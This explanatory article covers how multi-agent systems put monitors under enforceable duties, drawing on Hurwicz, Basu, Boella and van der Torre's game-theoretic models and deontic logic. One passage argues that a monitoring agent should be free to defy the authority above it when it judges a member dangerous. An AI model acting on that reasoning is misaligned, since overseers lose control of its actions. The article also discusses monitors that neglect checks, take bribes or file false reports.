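# Controlling monitors who may not be trustworthy by giving them duties and penalties

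## Why can a principal not simply rely on its monitors?

A monitor is a person or computer program with the duty to detect and punish breaches of a rule. Ticket inspectors, auditors and police officers are monitors, and so are the programs that police other programs in some computer networks. A monitor works for a principal, which is the person, institution or system that sets the rules. The agents who have to keep a rule are its subjects. Principals appoint monitors because they cannot watch every subject themselves, but a monitor is also an agent with its own aims, which may not include the dull or unpopular work of enforcement. One answer is to put monitors under duties too, and to punish them for neglect. The computer scientists Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre set out such a scheme in 2003 for multi-agent systems, which are collections of programs that each decide what to do.

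The worry that monitors may themselves need monitoring is old. In *Satire 6*, the Roman poet Juvenal answers friends who advise him to lock his wife indoors by asking "who will ward the warders?", and adds that the wife will begin with them. Some five centuries earlier, in Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a guardian of the city is the last person who should get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) compared the two views in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*. He thought a glance at the newspapers showed that overseeing officials is not absurd, but he considered it an open question how far such oversight can work.

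### A file-sharing community

Suppose the members of a community download files from one another's computers. This works only as long as members also offer files, which is a nuisance because it slows down their own connections and mostly benefits strangers. The community's operator has a rule that every member must share. The operator is the principal, and the members are the subjects. Files travel directly between members' machines, where the operator cannot see them, so the operator has appointed a monitor, who must check whether members are sharing and fine any who are not.

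The monitor can neglect its duty in two ways. It can skip checks, which take time and use some of its own connection, and a skipped check leaves no trace. It can also find a member who shares nothing and let the matter drop, perhaps because the offender is a friend or would make trouble over the fine. Or the monitor can take a bribe smaller than the fine to stay silent, which leaves it and the offender better off at the operator's expense. Economists call this collusion. Juvenal describes it too, in a variant of the same lines where the warders stay silent about the wife's affairs because she sleeps with them in return.

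These problems are hard for the operator to detect, because an empty list of fines could mean that the monitor is idle, lenient or corrupt, or that every member is sharing.

### Obligations and gates

An obligation here is a requirement that an agent can violate and can be sanctioned for violating. A violation is behaviour that breaches the rules, whether or not anyone punishes it. A sanction is a loss that somebody imposes on an agent because of a violation. For example, on many railways a passenger can board a train without a ticket. Doing so is a violation even if no inspector comes. If an inspector does come and fines the passenger, the fine is the sanction.

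Many metro systems instead have entrance gates that stay shut until the passenger presents a ticket. This is prevention, which researchers on multi-agent systems call "regimentation". The principal makes the violation impossible, so it doesn't need to punish it. Gates appeal to a principal who distrusts its staff, because nobody has to decide, case by case, whether to enforce the rule. But if a passenger can jump over the gate, the ticket rule is again an obligation that can be broken, and the metro needs inspectors.

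Putting gates everywhere was long the usual approach in software. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) cites a complaint from the early 1990s that designers mostly ruled out illegal behaviour by specification, and so never specified what should happen when it occurred anyway. Boella and colleagues instead treat rules as soft constraints, which agents can break. They define a normative multi-agent system as one whose agents can decide whether to follow the rules. A normative system consists of the rules and the power to issue them, judge breaches and punish. When the rules are soft, the system needs someone to watch for breaches and sanction them. Boella and colleagues suggest "police agents" for this, but these agents can also decide whether to follow the rules that apply to them.

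The file-sharing operator could try a gate of its own, such as software that refuses downloads to any member who has uploaded nothing. Such software can count files, but it is much worse at detecting whether a file named after a film contains the film or just noise. Gates for the monitor are even harder to build, because neglect is mostly a failure to act, which a gate is poorly suited to prevent. The operator can stop the monitor from logging off until it has ticked a box beside every member's name, but this does not make the monitor look at what the members are doing.

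The monitor is also often the first to interpret a rule. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) point out in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* that people interpret rules as well as obeying or breaking them. If a monitor decides that a member who offers a single damaged file is "sharing", it is unclear whether the monitor has done its duty.

### What the monitor stands to gain or lose

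If the monitor has a real choice, what it does depends on what it gains or loses from each option, which in turn depends on what the other agents do. Game theory is the standard tool for such situations, and *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2007) applies it to artificial agents.

A payoff is a number for how good a result is to a particular agent. Hurwicz distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the physical fact. In the American election of 2000, the outcome was that George W. Bush became president, and the payoffs were how the people involved felt about it. A legislator can change which outcome follows from which action but cannot directly change what people like, so a new law changes payoffs only through outcomes.

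When outcomes are uncertain, people should weigh the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a train ticket costs 3 euros, the fine for travelling without one is 60 euros, and an inspector checks one trip in ten. A passenger who never buys a ticket loses an average of 6 euros per trip, which is more than the fare, so a passenger who cares only about money buys the ticket. Now suppose the inspector lets two of every three offenders go. The chance of a fine drops to one in thirty, the expected loss drops to 2 euros, and the same passenger stops buying tickets. The written rule still sets a fine of 60 euros, but because of the inspector's leniency it no longer deters this passenger.

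An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. It can be a bad outcome. Suppose checking takes the file-sharing monitor some effort and brings it no benefit. If no member shares and the monitor never checks, a member who started to share would only slow down its own connection, and a monitor who started to check would only waste effort. This is therefore an equilibrium, and a community can stay stuck in it. The operator wants the members to share and the monitor to check, but that is not an equilibrium. The monitor would save effort by no longer checking, and the members could then stop sharing without being caught.

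Choices can include statements, which may be false. Hurwicz takes his example from the economist Paul Samuelson, who in the 1950s examined a scheme under which each person pays for a public good according to how much that person says they want it. If everyone else has answered truthfully, the last person to answer will generally gain by understating how much they want the good, because they pay less and still enjoy it, so truth-telling is not an equilibrium. The monitor also chooses what to tell the operator, so whether its report that all the members are sharing is true depends on what it gets for saying so.

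When agents act in turn and each can foresee how the next will reason, we can predict what they will do by starting with the last one and working backwards. In the file-sharing community, the operator writes the rule, a member decides whether to share, and the monitor then decides whether to check and fine. If fining takes effort and the monitor faces no consequences for doing nothing, it will not fine anyone. The member can foresee this, so it does not share. The operator could have predicted both decisions before writing the rule, and so known that it would not change anyone's behaviour.

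This argument assumes that the member knows, or can guess, what the monitor cares about, and that the monitor cares only about effort and gain. Its first step fails for Glaucon's guardians, who would punish offenders even if they gained nothing by it. Some real officials are surely like that. A principal that relies on its monitors is betting that it has appointed such people or programs, and it usually has to do so before it has seen them at work.

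Economists have often assumed, without noticing, that monitors will do their job. *The republic of beliefs*, a 2015 World Bank working paper by Basu, finds a flaw of method in much of the economic analysis of law. In the standard models, citizens weigh a fine against the gain from an offence, while police and magistrates automatically do what the law requires. Basu points to developing economies, where people often complain that laws look good on paper but nobody implements them. A piece on his argument in ThePrint describes excellently drafted Indian laws that go unused while police and magistrates ignore violations. It also discusses the reverse puzzle of why "ink on paper" should ever affect anyone's behaviour. Basu's answer is that a law gets its force from people's beliefs, including their beliefs about what other people believe. The train passenger, for example, decides whether to buy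 a ticket based on what they expect the inspector to do.

### The legal game and the true game

Hurwicz denies that an equilibrium enforces itself. Economists sometimes claim that it does, and that an enforcer therefore has nothing to do, because no player can gain by being the only one to deviate. This argument depends on two assumptions: that players will consider only the moves the rules allow, and that some machinery reliably produces the outcomes the rules attach to those moves.

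Without the first assumption, players can choose illegal strategies as well as legal ones. The legal game, which the legislator wants people to play, contains only the legal strategies. The true game contains both kinds, along with the actual consequences of each. Hurwicz grants that a few people would never consider an illegal move, but he analyzes those who might risk one.

In the operator's legal game, which includes only permitted moves, a member chooses which files to share and at what hours, and the monitor chooses whom to check first and fines every offender it finds. This game may well have an equilibrium, in which no member would gain by sharing different files and the monitor would not gain by checking in a different order. In the true game, a member can also share nothing, and the monitor can also skip the checks, excuse the offenders or take their money. The legal game's equilibrium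 gives the operator no assurance against any of these, because a player who would gain nothing by switching to another legal strategy may still gain a great deal by switching to an illegal one.

In Hurwicz's terms, enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. A strong version requires every illegal strategy to be worse for the player using it than some legal strategy. A weaker version requires only that no player be worse off for staying within the law. Hurwicz thought it reasonable to settle for something weaker still, because even a normally law-abiding player may do worse by obeying the law when everyone else breaks it. An honest inspector in a department where all the others take bribes could be in this position if colleagues quietly cancel the fines. This suggests a test based on equilibrium, and Hurwicz uses one for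 implementation, his broader term for making an institution work. The test requires the equilibrium outcomes of the true game to match those the legislation is meant to produce.

Hurwicz insists that implementing a rule takes more than writing it down. Social Security in the United States, for example, needs legislation, but it also needs money and someone to verify who is entitled to what. Similarly, the operator can add a rule that a monitor who neglects its checks must be penalized. In the legal game, that rule is enough to make neglect bring a loss. In the true game, the monitor loses only if another agent learns of the neglect and acts on it, and that agent has its own aims and may need watching too.

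The loss can also be of future rewards, rather than a fine. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2019), a lecture in honour of Hurwicz, argues that officials refrain from abusing their power only when they can count on future rewards for good service. A monitor with a comfortable post has something to lose even if the rules contain no penalty, provided it believes it would lose the post for neglecting its duties.

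A duty changes what a self-interested monitor does only if, in the true game and given what it expects everyone else to do, the monitor does better by checking and punishing than by skipping the check, excusing the offender or selling its silence. A duty may deter some of these alternatives but not others. For example, a modest penalty can be enough to get a lazy monitor to check, but much smaller than the bribe an offender will pay it to stay silent.

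## How can a system put its monitors under duties of their own?

A monitor's duty has force only if another agent penalizes neglect, and the principal is the obvious agent to do this. Boella and van der Torre (2003) modelled this arrangement in *Norm governed multiagent systems*. In earlier models, the normative system was usually a single authority that imposed obligations on everyone else. In theirs, subjects have to keep the rules, monitors (which they call "defender agents") have a duty to watch for violations and apply sanctions, and the normative system issues the rules and watches the monitors. They showed that the system can delegate detection and punishment in this way when the subjects predict what the monitors will do and the monitors predict what the system will do.

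In *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, Boella and van der Torre work through this kind of reasoning in detail for networks whose members control their own files and servers. A central authority cannot force these members to grant or refuse access, so it has to motivate them, for example by threatening to exclude them. Boella and van der Torre see advantages in leaving control with the members even where a central authority could take it over, because central administration is a heavy burden, local agents handle unusual cases better, and central rules go out of date.

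The idea of treating a normative system as an agent goes back to work by Guido Boella and Leonardo Lesmo in 2002. They argued that rules are useless without sanctions, and that a model cannot assume a sanction will follow a violation, because someone has to decide that the behaviour was a violation and then decide to punish it. They therefore described the normative system as an agent that makes these decisions. Boella and van der Torre explain in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems* that this agent is a social construction, which exists only because the community's members accept it. A list of rules has no goals of its own, so the agent's goals are interests that some or all of the members have handed over to it, such as avoiding accidents. Treating the system as an agent lets a subject consider how it will react to a choice, much as a chess player considers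 how an opponent will reply. In the file-sharing community, the operator acts for the system, so the system's goals are the operator's.

### An obligation in six parts

Suppose at first that the community is small enough for the operator to do its own checking. The rule is that any member who has downloaded something this week must share. Boella and van der Torre's definition breaks such an obligation into six wants, five held by the operator and one by the member.

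In the table below, q stands for "the member has downloaded something this week", x for "the member shares" and s for the fine. ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". V(¬x) is the operator's decision to count not sharing as a violation. An arrow leads from a condition to what the agent wants under that condition, and ⊤ marks something the agent wants in every case.

| Who wants it | Rule | Meaning | Kind of want |
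|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | q → x | A member who has downloaded should share | Goal and desire |
| Operator | q ∧ ¬x → V(¬x) | If such a member doesn't share, count it as a violation | Goal and desire |
| Operator | ⊤ → ¬V(¬x) | Have no violations | Desire |
| Operator | V(¬x) → s | Fine a member for a violation | Goal and desire |
| Operator | ⊤ → ¬s | Fine nobody | Desire |
| Member | ⊤ → ¬s | Pay no fine | Desire |

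An agent in this model first compares the goals that each option would leave unfulfilled, and considers its desires only if that comparison doesn't decide the matter. If a member has downloaded and doesn't share, one of the operator's goals is already unfulfilled. Letting the member off would leave another unfulfilled, so the operator counts the violation and imposes the fine, although it would rather not. If the member does share, none of the operator's goals requires a fine, so it follows its desires to have no violations and fine nobody, and neither counts a violation nor imposes a fine.

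The rule would fail without the operator's reluctance to impose fines. An operator that liked collecting fines would also fine the members who share, so sharing would protect nobody. Boella and van der Torre include this reluctance in *Contracts in Multiagent Systems* because a norm has no effect unless the authority withholds penalties for as long as nobody breaks it. The member must also dislike the fine, or the fine gives it no motive to share.

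The definition separates judging from punishing, so a member may expect a breach to go unpunished for several reasons. The operator may not notice it, may notice it but not count it as a violation, or may count it as a violation but not impose the fine. *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) says that its model accounts for many ways in which an agent can violate a norm while believing that no sanction will follow. A member may also expect the fine and still prefer it to sharing.

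All of this depends on what the member believes. In the formal definition, a member believes it has an obligation when it believes all six wants are in place. The member can learn what the operator officially wants from a published rulebook, but it is harder to know whether the operator would really punish anyone, since nobody can inspect a goal. Boella and van der Torre accept that the only evidence is whether the operator does sanction violators.

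### Predicting the monitor

Now suppose the community grows and the operator appoints a monitor to take over judging and fining members. The operator places the monitor under an obligation with the same six parts, but this time the required act is a judgement. When a member doesn't share, the monitor must count that as a violation. The operator wants the monitor to do so. If the monitor fails, the operator wants to count that failure as a violation too and penalize the monitor, but would rather not have to. The monitor would rather not be penalized.

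Boella and van der Torre describe the monitor's duty as recognizing violations and sanctioning them, but their formal definition covers only the recognizing. The monitor issues fines because they also give it the goal of fining whatever it has counted as a violation. A monitor without that goal could record every violation, fine nobody and still fulfill the formal duty. An operator that doubts its monitor should therefore include fining in the duty as well.

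A member deciding whether to share has to predict what the monitor will do. The monitor's choice depends on what the operator will do to it, so the member must predict the operator too. Boella and van der Torre call this recursive modelling. Formally, the member holds a profile of the monitor, made up of the beliefs, desires and goals that the member attributes to it. That profile contains a second one, which describes the operator as the member thinks the monitor sees it. The nesting stops there because no agent in the model watches the operator, which leaves the operator with nobody's reaction to predict.

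For each of its options, the member works out what the monitor would believe, what the monitor could do about it, and how the operator would respond, and then compares the results. It assumes that the operator will choose its own best response and that the monitor, expecting this, will choose its own best option. This is the usual backward reasoning for games played in turns, except that it relies throughout on the member's guesses about the others, which may be wrong.

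What a monitor can observe matters as much as its motives. In the model, an agent updates the facts it can observe and assumes that everything else has stayed the same unless it has a reason to think otherwise. In one of Boella and van der Torre's examples, two true statements become false, but an agent can observe only one of them. It corrects its belief about that one and goes on believing the other. Similarly, a monitor that cannot see whether a member's files are still available will go on believing that the member shares them. A member who knows this can stop sharing without fear of being caught by that monitor, even if the monitor is dutiful.

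### The file-sharing case worked backwards

In a simple example of how the predictions fit together, each agent has an order of preference and can see what the others have done. The member would most like to share nothing and pay no fine, then to share, and least of all to pay the fine. When a member isn't sharing, the monitor would most like to ignore this without being penalized, then to go to the trouble of fining the member, and least of all to ignore the member and be penalized. Both are what Boella and van der Torre call selfish agents, who put their own goals before the system's.

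The operator may or may not prefer penalizing an idle monitor to letting it off. If it does, the monitor can foresee the penalty, so it would fine any member who didn't share. The member can foresee that fine, so it shares. Nobody then pays anything, because the monitor finds no violation to punish and the operator finds no neglect.

Suppose instead that the operator would rather not penalize an idle monitor, perhaps because the operator has no replacement or sees no point in a penalty once the harm is done. The monitor is then in the same position as one with no duty, so it fines nobody and the member shares nothing.

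| Decision | Operator prefers to penalize neglect | Operator prefers to let neglect go |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, facing an idle monitor | Penalizes it | Does nothing |
| Monitor, facing a member who doesn't share | Fines the member | Ignores the member |
| Member | Shares | Doesn't share |

The rulebook and the preferences of the member and the monitor are the same in both cases. The lenient operator may want its members to share just as much as the strict one does. The two operators differ only in their attitude to penalizing the monitor, but that is enough to make first the monitor and then the member stop complying.

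The member acts on what it thinks the monitor expects, much as Basu's account of law would suggest, so the operator's true preferences don't affect the member's decision. A lenient operator can therefore get full compliance from members who wrongly believe that the monitor fears the operator. Since they all share, the monitor never has to decide whether to fine anyone, and the members never discover that the operator is lenient. The opposite mistake is easier to correct. A member who wrongly thinks the operator is lenient will stop sharing, and a monitor that knows better will fine it.

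### Obedient and disobedient monitors

A principal can control its monitor completely and still fail to control the subject. Boella and van der Torre give the example of a provider that controls access to a resource, such as a file server, and would like to let members use it in certain circumstances. The community's central authority wants a ban without exceptions and will treat any leniency as a violation by the provider. The provider gives in and does its duty as a monitor, punishing a member it would rather have excused. But the member wants access more than it minds the sanction, so it uses the resource anyway and accepts the punishment.

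In another example, a monitor defies the authority. The authority requires the provider to admit members, although the provider's own rule forbids this. Normally the provider lets them in, because it cares more about not committing a violation than about enforcing its ban. But Boella and van der Torre conclude that if it believes a particular member is a hacker who will damage the system, it would rather violate the authority's requirement and punish the hacker.

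The listed rules don't quite imply this conclusion, because under them the hacker's access leads to damage whatever the provider does afterwards. The conclusion also requires a rule that punishment limits the damage, perhaps by cutting the hacker off. With that rule, the example is a good argument for letting monitors choose whether to obey. The provider may know something about this member that the authority doesn't, and if it could not disobey, it would have to leave the hacker alone.

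An older approach avoids the chain of predictions. In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz distinguished controllable agents, whose behaviour the designer decides, from uncontrollable agents, which pursue their own ends. The designer can influence the uncontrollable agents by programming the controllable ones to punish them. A controllable agent carries out its threat even when doing so leaves it worse off, because it has no preferences of its own that could override its program.

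Brafman and Tennenholtz thus assume that the designer can trust its punishers, whereas Boella and van der Torre's operator has to give its monitor a reason to punish. The assumption is reasonable if the designer runs the punishing programs on its own machines. It is much less reasonable in a file-sharing community where the monitor is a member who can alter the software on its own computer, because the operator has no more control over that monitor than over the members it watches.

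Boella and van der Torre show that under some beliefs and preferences, a selfish monitor would punish and selfish subjects would therefore comply. A principal can't learn from this result how likely real agents are to have those beliefs and preferences, partly because the model ranks outcomes without putting numbers on them. It can't represent a train passenger who weighs a 60-euro fine against a one-in-ten chance of inspection. In the model, avoiding a fine either outranks the member's wish not to share or it doesn't, and a monitor either can observe a fact or cannot. Halving the number of inspections would make no difference in the model, though on a real railway it could lead a passenger to stop paying. The effort of checking can appear only as one more item in the monitor's ranking.

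The model also leaves out bribery. Each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and Boella and van der Torre assume that a reaction affects only the agent who acted just before. The member therefore cannot come back to the monitor with a bribe. A modeller could allow this, but the ranking would show only whether the monitor prefers a particular bribe to doing its duty, not how much money it would take to sway it.

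### Judges, policemen and the power to decide

So far a single monitor has done everything from noticing a breach to collecting the fine. *Game specification in normative multiagent system* (Boella and van der Torre, 2004) divides this work among several roles, based on the separation of powers. Legislators can create and revise obligations, judges can count a citizen's behaviour as a violation, and policemen can sanction it. Citizens, who are the subjects, still have to predict how others will react, but to predict whether a breach will lead to a fine they now have to consider both the judge and the policeman.

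Dividing enforcement between a policeman and a judge gives a distrustful principal some protection against abuse. A policeman who wants to extort money from a member who shares cannot invent a violation, because only the judge can declare one. But an offender escapes punishment if either official fails to act, so it needs to bribe only one of them. The principal also has two officials to watch, each with its own duty.

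*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "institutions" for special agents or frameworks that monitor, enforce and maintain norms. The distinction matters a great deal because an agent may have a lot to gain from neglecting this work, unlike a framework such as software that deducts fines automatically.

In law, procedural norms are rules that tell officials how to do their jobs. *Substantive and procedural norms in normative multiagent systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2008) applies the term to software agents. Its procedural norms address agents who play a role in the normative system, for example to motivate them to recognize violations or apply sanctions. "Members must share" is a substantive norm, and "the monitor must fine members who don't share" is a procedural one. Procedural norms are instrumental, meaning they exist to serve other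 norms, so a principal should be careful about judging its success by how well its officials keep them. The provider that punished a determined intruder kept its procedural norm perfectly, but the intrusion still happened.

A duty to punish is different from a right to punish. In *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, Fornara and Colombetti list authorizations and norms as separate parts of their model. A monitor that is authorized to fine members but has no duty to do so does nothing wrong if it leaves a member who doesn't share unpunished. If it has the duty but not the authorization, it must impose fines that members can dismiss as invalid.

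A judge can also create the fact it announces. The philosopher John Searle described rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", by which a piece of paper, for example, counts as a five-euro bill. In an example from Boella and van der Torre, a field that someone has fenced counts as that person's property. Unlike the physical fence, the property exists only within the normative system. This version of the model represents the step from fence to property directly, as one of the system's beliefs.

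Boella and van der Torre (2006), in *Delegation of Power in Normative Multiagent Systems*, argue that in many cases an agent acting for the system has to take this step. In this arrangement, which they call delegation of power, the agent's act creates the official fact, and the system has a goal that the fact be recognized. Without that goal, the system would be indifferent to how the monitor ruled. If the system handed over the goal without the power, the monitor could look for members who don't share, but its findings would have no official standing.

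This power to classify makes neglect harder to establish. If the monitor rules that a friend's one damaged file counts as sharing, there is officially no violation for the monitor to have left unpunished. Similarly, the system can let people into fenced fields beside a river either by permitting them to enter or by ruling that such fields are not property. People may enter in both cases, but only the first makes an exception to the rule against trespassing.

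In Boella and van der Torre's paper on virtual communities, the monitor's formal duty depends on what the member did, not on how the monitor classified it. If the member doesn't share files, the monitor must count that as a violation, and it breaches its duty if it rules otherwise. The operator can hold the monitor to this duty only if the operator has its own information about the member's files and its own view of what "sharing" means.

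With several monitors, the principal also has to decide who is to blame when a duty is neglected. Research on group norms, which are rules that apply to several agents together, distinguishes the agents who must act from those who answer for the result. If five monitors share the work, the rule could mean that each monitor must check every member, that one check per member is enough, or that the monitors must do the checks together. If one check is enough, each monitor can leave it to the others, and the operator will struggle to tell which one neglected its duty.

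The operator can avoid this by making one of the five responsible for all of them. This chief monitor is penalized whenever a member gets away with not sharing, so it has a reason to make sure the other four do their work. It becomes a second-level monitor, an agent that checks whether monitors have done their duty. The operator then has to watch only the chief, but must be willing to penalize it.

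## Does a duty to punish imply that punishment will follow?

A monitor with a duty to fine offenders ought to fine them, but it will not necessarily do so. Everyday language blurs this distinction. For example, a railway poster may warn that inspectors will fine passengers without tickets, when the railway's rules establish only that inspectors ought to fine them.

Deontic logic, the study of reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition, distinguishes the claim that a monitor ought to punish from the claim that it does. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) describes the field's standard system. In this system, every situation has one or more ideal alternatives, and something ought to be the case if it holds in all of them. The situation itself may not be ideal. Suppose a monitor ignores a member who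 isn't sharing, but fines the member in every ideal alternative. The monitor then ought to fine the member, even though it doesn't. Its duty implies only that it is permitted to impose the fine, because the standard system treats whatever is obligatory as permitted.

Parent and van der Torre (2014), in *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning*, define a violation as a case where something is obligatory but not the case. If "ought" implied "will", every violation would be a contradiction, and nobody could describe neglect.

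### Rules as pairs

The standard system contains statements about what is obligatory but not the rules that make it so, which is awkward for a community with a written rulebook. An older difficulty is Jørgensen's dilemma. The command "Fine that member!" is neither true nor false, so it cannot serve as a premise in an ordinary argument. But the statement that the monitor ought to fine that member under the community's rules is either true or false.

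Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, deals with both problems by storing rules separately from statements. Each rule is a pair (φ, ψ), where φ is a condition and ψ is what ought to happen if the condition holds. The logic takes facts as input and produces obligations as output. As before, let x stand for "the member shares" and s for "the monitor fines the member". The monitor's duty is the pair (¬x, s). Given the fact ¬x, we can derive the obligation s, a step that logicians call detachment. Nothing in the logic adds s to the facts. To conclude that the monitor will impose the fine, we would need a further premise about what the monitor wants or usually does.

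Software can derive obligations from rules and facts. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) translates this derivation into the standard problem of whether a logical formula can be true. It distinguishes two tasks, checking whether a particular obligation follows and generating all the obligations that do. A monitor that could only check would have to guess which duties it might have, and could miss an important one.

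### A receipt for money not yet paid

Chaining detachments, where one obligation is used to trigger the next rule, is sometimes harmless. Makinson gives an example from a publisher's instructions to authors. If the text area is 25 by 15 centimetres, the main text must be in 12-point type, and if the main text is in 12-point type, the references must be in 10-point type. An author with a text area of that size can conclude that the references must be in 10-point type.

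His other example, which he credits to Sven Ove Hansson, has the same form. John must pay Peter the $1000 he owes him. If John pays, Peter must give him a receipt. But Peter doesn't owe John a receipt until John has paid, and John may never pay.

The step that fails here is deontic detachment, which infers "q ought to be so" from "p ought to be so" and "if p, then q ought to be so". Factual detachment reaches the same conclusion from the fact that p is so. Makinson suggests two possible reasons why chaining duties causes trouble: the payment has to come before the receipt, and the two duties fall on different people. The author who picks the type sizes is responsible for both of them, but Peter has no control over whether John pays.

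The same mistake is easy to make about monitors. If a member doesn't share, the monitor must fine it, and if the monitor fines it, the member must pay. Chaining the two rules would mean that a member who doesn't share already owes a fine, even if the monitor hasn't imposed one. It would also hide the risk that the monitor neglects its duty, because anyone who assumes the monitor will do its duty has no reason to consult the rule for monitors who don't.

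### One agent at a time

Pigozzi and van der Torre turn Makinson's point into a procedure. Each agent may assume that it will keep the rules itself, but not that anyone else will. We must specify which agent controls each action. Here the member controls sharing and paying, the monitor controls fining, and the operator controls punishing the monitor. A single agent must control everything a given rule requires, so that it is always clear whom the rule binds.

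Let N be the set of rules and F the set of facts. For an agent a, we first select the rules that bind a and that the facts still leave room to satisfy:

N_a = {(φ, ψ) ∈ N : a controls ψ, and F ∪ {φ} ⊭ ¬ψ}

The sign ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail". A rule therefore drops out if the facts, together with its condition, exclude what it requires. We then build a's list of obligations in rounds, starting with an empty list:

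E₀ = ∅

Eₙ₊₁ = {ψ : (φ, ψ) ∈ N_a and F ∪ Eₙ ⊨ φ}

We work out each agent's obligations separately, in rounds. In each round, we add what a rule requires if its condition follows from the facts together with the obligations already on the agent's list. If the new list would contradict the facts, we keep the old one. The agent's obligations are everything that follows logically from its lists. No agent's list includes another agent's obligations.

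In the file-sharing community, let p stand for "the member pays the fine" and u for "the operator punishes the monitor". As before, ⊤ means "in every case". There are four rules:

- (⊤, x): the member must share.
- (¬x, s): if the member doesn't share, the monitor must fine it.
- (s, p): if the monitor fines the member, the member must pay.
- (¬x ∧ ¬s, u): if the member doesn't share and the monitor doesn't fine it, the operator must punish the monitor.

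Suppose the only fact is that the member did not share, so F = {¬x}. This meets the condition of the monitor's rule, so the monitor must fine the member. The member doesn't have to pay yet, because that duty depends on s, which is one of the monitor's obligations but not a fact. The operator's duty depends on ¬s, which is not a fact either. The rule about sharing produces no obligation for this period because the member can no longer satisfy it, but it is still a rule and the member has broken it.

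| Facts | Member must | Monitor must | Operator must |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member did not share | Do nothing further yet | Fine the member | Do nothing yet |
| The member did not share, and the monitor fined it | Pay | Fine the member (already done) | Do nothing |
| The member did not share, and the monitor did not fine it | Do nothing further | Do nothing further, having broken its rule | Punish the monitor |

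In the last case, the operator ought to punish the monitor, but again this does not imply that it will. A rule that penalized lenient operators would only add another obligation. To predict what the operator will do, the member needs to know the operator's preferences, as in Boella and van der Torre's 2003 model.

The procedure leaves out time, which matters for the operator's rule. A monitor that has done nothing for a month can say it will deal with the case next week. Makinson notes that some rules require something to happen eventually and others require it within a short time. If the monitor only has to fine offenders eventually, there may never be a point at which it has failed to do so, and the operator's duty to punish it may never arise. A principal that wants to penalize neglect should therefore set a deadline.

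The four rules also give the monitor no duty to look for offenders. It must fine a member who doesn't share, but it can act only on what it knows, and it can avoid finding out by never checking. The operator needs another rule that requires the monitor to check in every case.

### Reporting a check that never happened

Suppose the operator adds that rule and also requires the monitor to report every check it makes. The procedure first adds the duty to check to the monitor's list, then the duty to report a check, because it lets the monitor assume that it will comply. This is fine for a monitor that is going to check, but a monitor that doesn't intend to check still gets a duty to report a check. If it fulfils only that duty, its report is false.

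So an agent's assumption about itself can be unsafe too. Parent and van der Torre cite an example from the philosopher John Broome in which you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. It doesn't seem to follow that you ought to eat heartily, since you may not exercise.

Parent and van der Torre propose that the conclusion should include the earlier duty. From "the monitor ought to check" and "if it checks, it ought to report", we may conclude that it ought to check and report, but not simply that it ought to report. Similarly, in the receipt example, we could say that it ought to be that John pays and Peter gives a receipt, without saying that Peter already owes one.

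This repair requires giving up a common principle called weakening, which says that a duty to do something implies a duty to do whatever logically follows from it. With weakening, the duty to check and report would again imply a separate duty to report. Giving it up is not much of a loss for anyone who supervises monitors, because weakening also turns a duty to fine a member into a duty to fine the member or take a bribe, which a corrupt monitor fulfils by taking the bribe. Logicians call this Ross's paradox, and their usual example is that a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it.

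### A duty to punish and a duty not to

A fair scheme of punishment must at least require the monitor to fine members who don't share and forbid it to fine those who do. These two rules, together with the rule that members must share and the fact that one member didn't, form a multi-agent version of Chisholm's paradox, one of the best-known problems in deontic logic.

In Roderick Chisholm's original example, a man ought to go to the help of his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. It seems obvious that he ought not to tell them he is coming, and that these four statements are consistent and independent of one another. Yet the natural ways of writing them in standard deontic logic either produce a contradiction or make one of them follow from another.

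With O for "it ought to be that", one way of writing the monitor's version is:

- O x: the member ought to share.
- ¬x → O s: if the member doesn't share, the monitor ought to fine it.
- O(x → ¬s): it ought to be that if the member shares, the monitor doesn't fine it.
- ¬x: the member doesn't share.

Because the member doesn't share, the monitor ought to fine it (O s). But the member ought to share, and it ought to be that members who share are not fined, so the monitor also ought not to fine it (O ¬s). This second conclusion would protect an offender from punishment because the offender ought to have behaved better. As the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* explains in its discussion of the original paradox, we cannot accept both factual and deontic detachment without restriction.

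The agent-by-agent procedure avoids the contradiction. It never adds the member's duty to share to the monitor's list, and since the member did not share, it discards the rule against fining members who do. This leaves the monitor with a duty to fine.

Pigozzi and van der Torre warn that separating the agents, or the times at which they act, can distract from the core of the problem. They cite a version that separates neither: there ought to be no dog; if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign; if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign; and there is a dog. One way to handle this is to set aside just enough rules that the obligations from the rest are consistent with the facts. If there are several ways to choose those rules, only what is obligatory under all of them counts. Here we set aside the ban on dogs, and the householder ought to put up a sign. Similarly, if a monitor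 has failed to check and the rules forbid it to report checks it hasn't made, we set aside the duty to check, and the monitor ought not to report a check.

### Ordering someone to give an order

Principals often want a monitor to impose rules as well as enforce them. Suppose the head of an office tells a manager to have an assistant photocopy a report, and the manager forgets. When the head asks for the copies, the assistant can reply that nobody asked for any. The head can then complain only about the manager. The head's order required the manager to instruct the assistant, and the assistant had no duty to make copies until the manager did.

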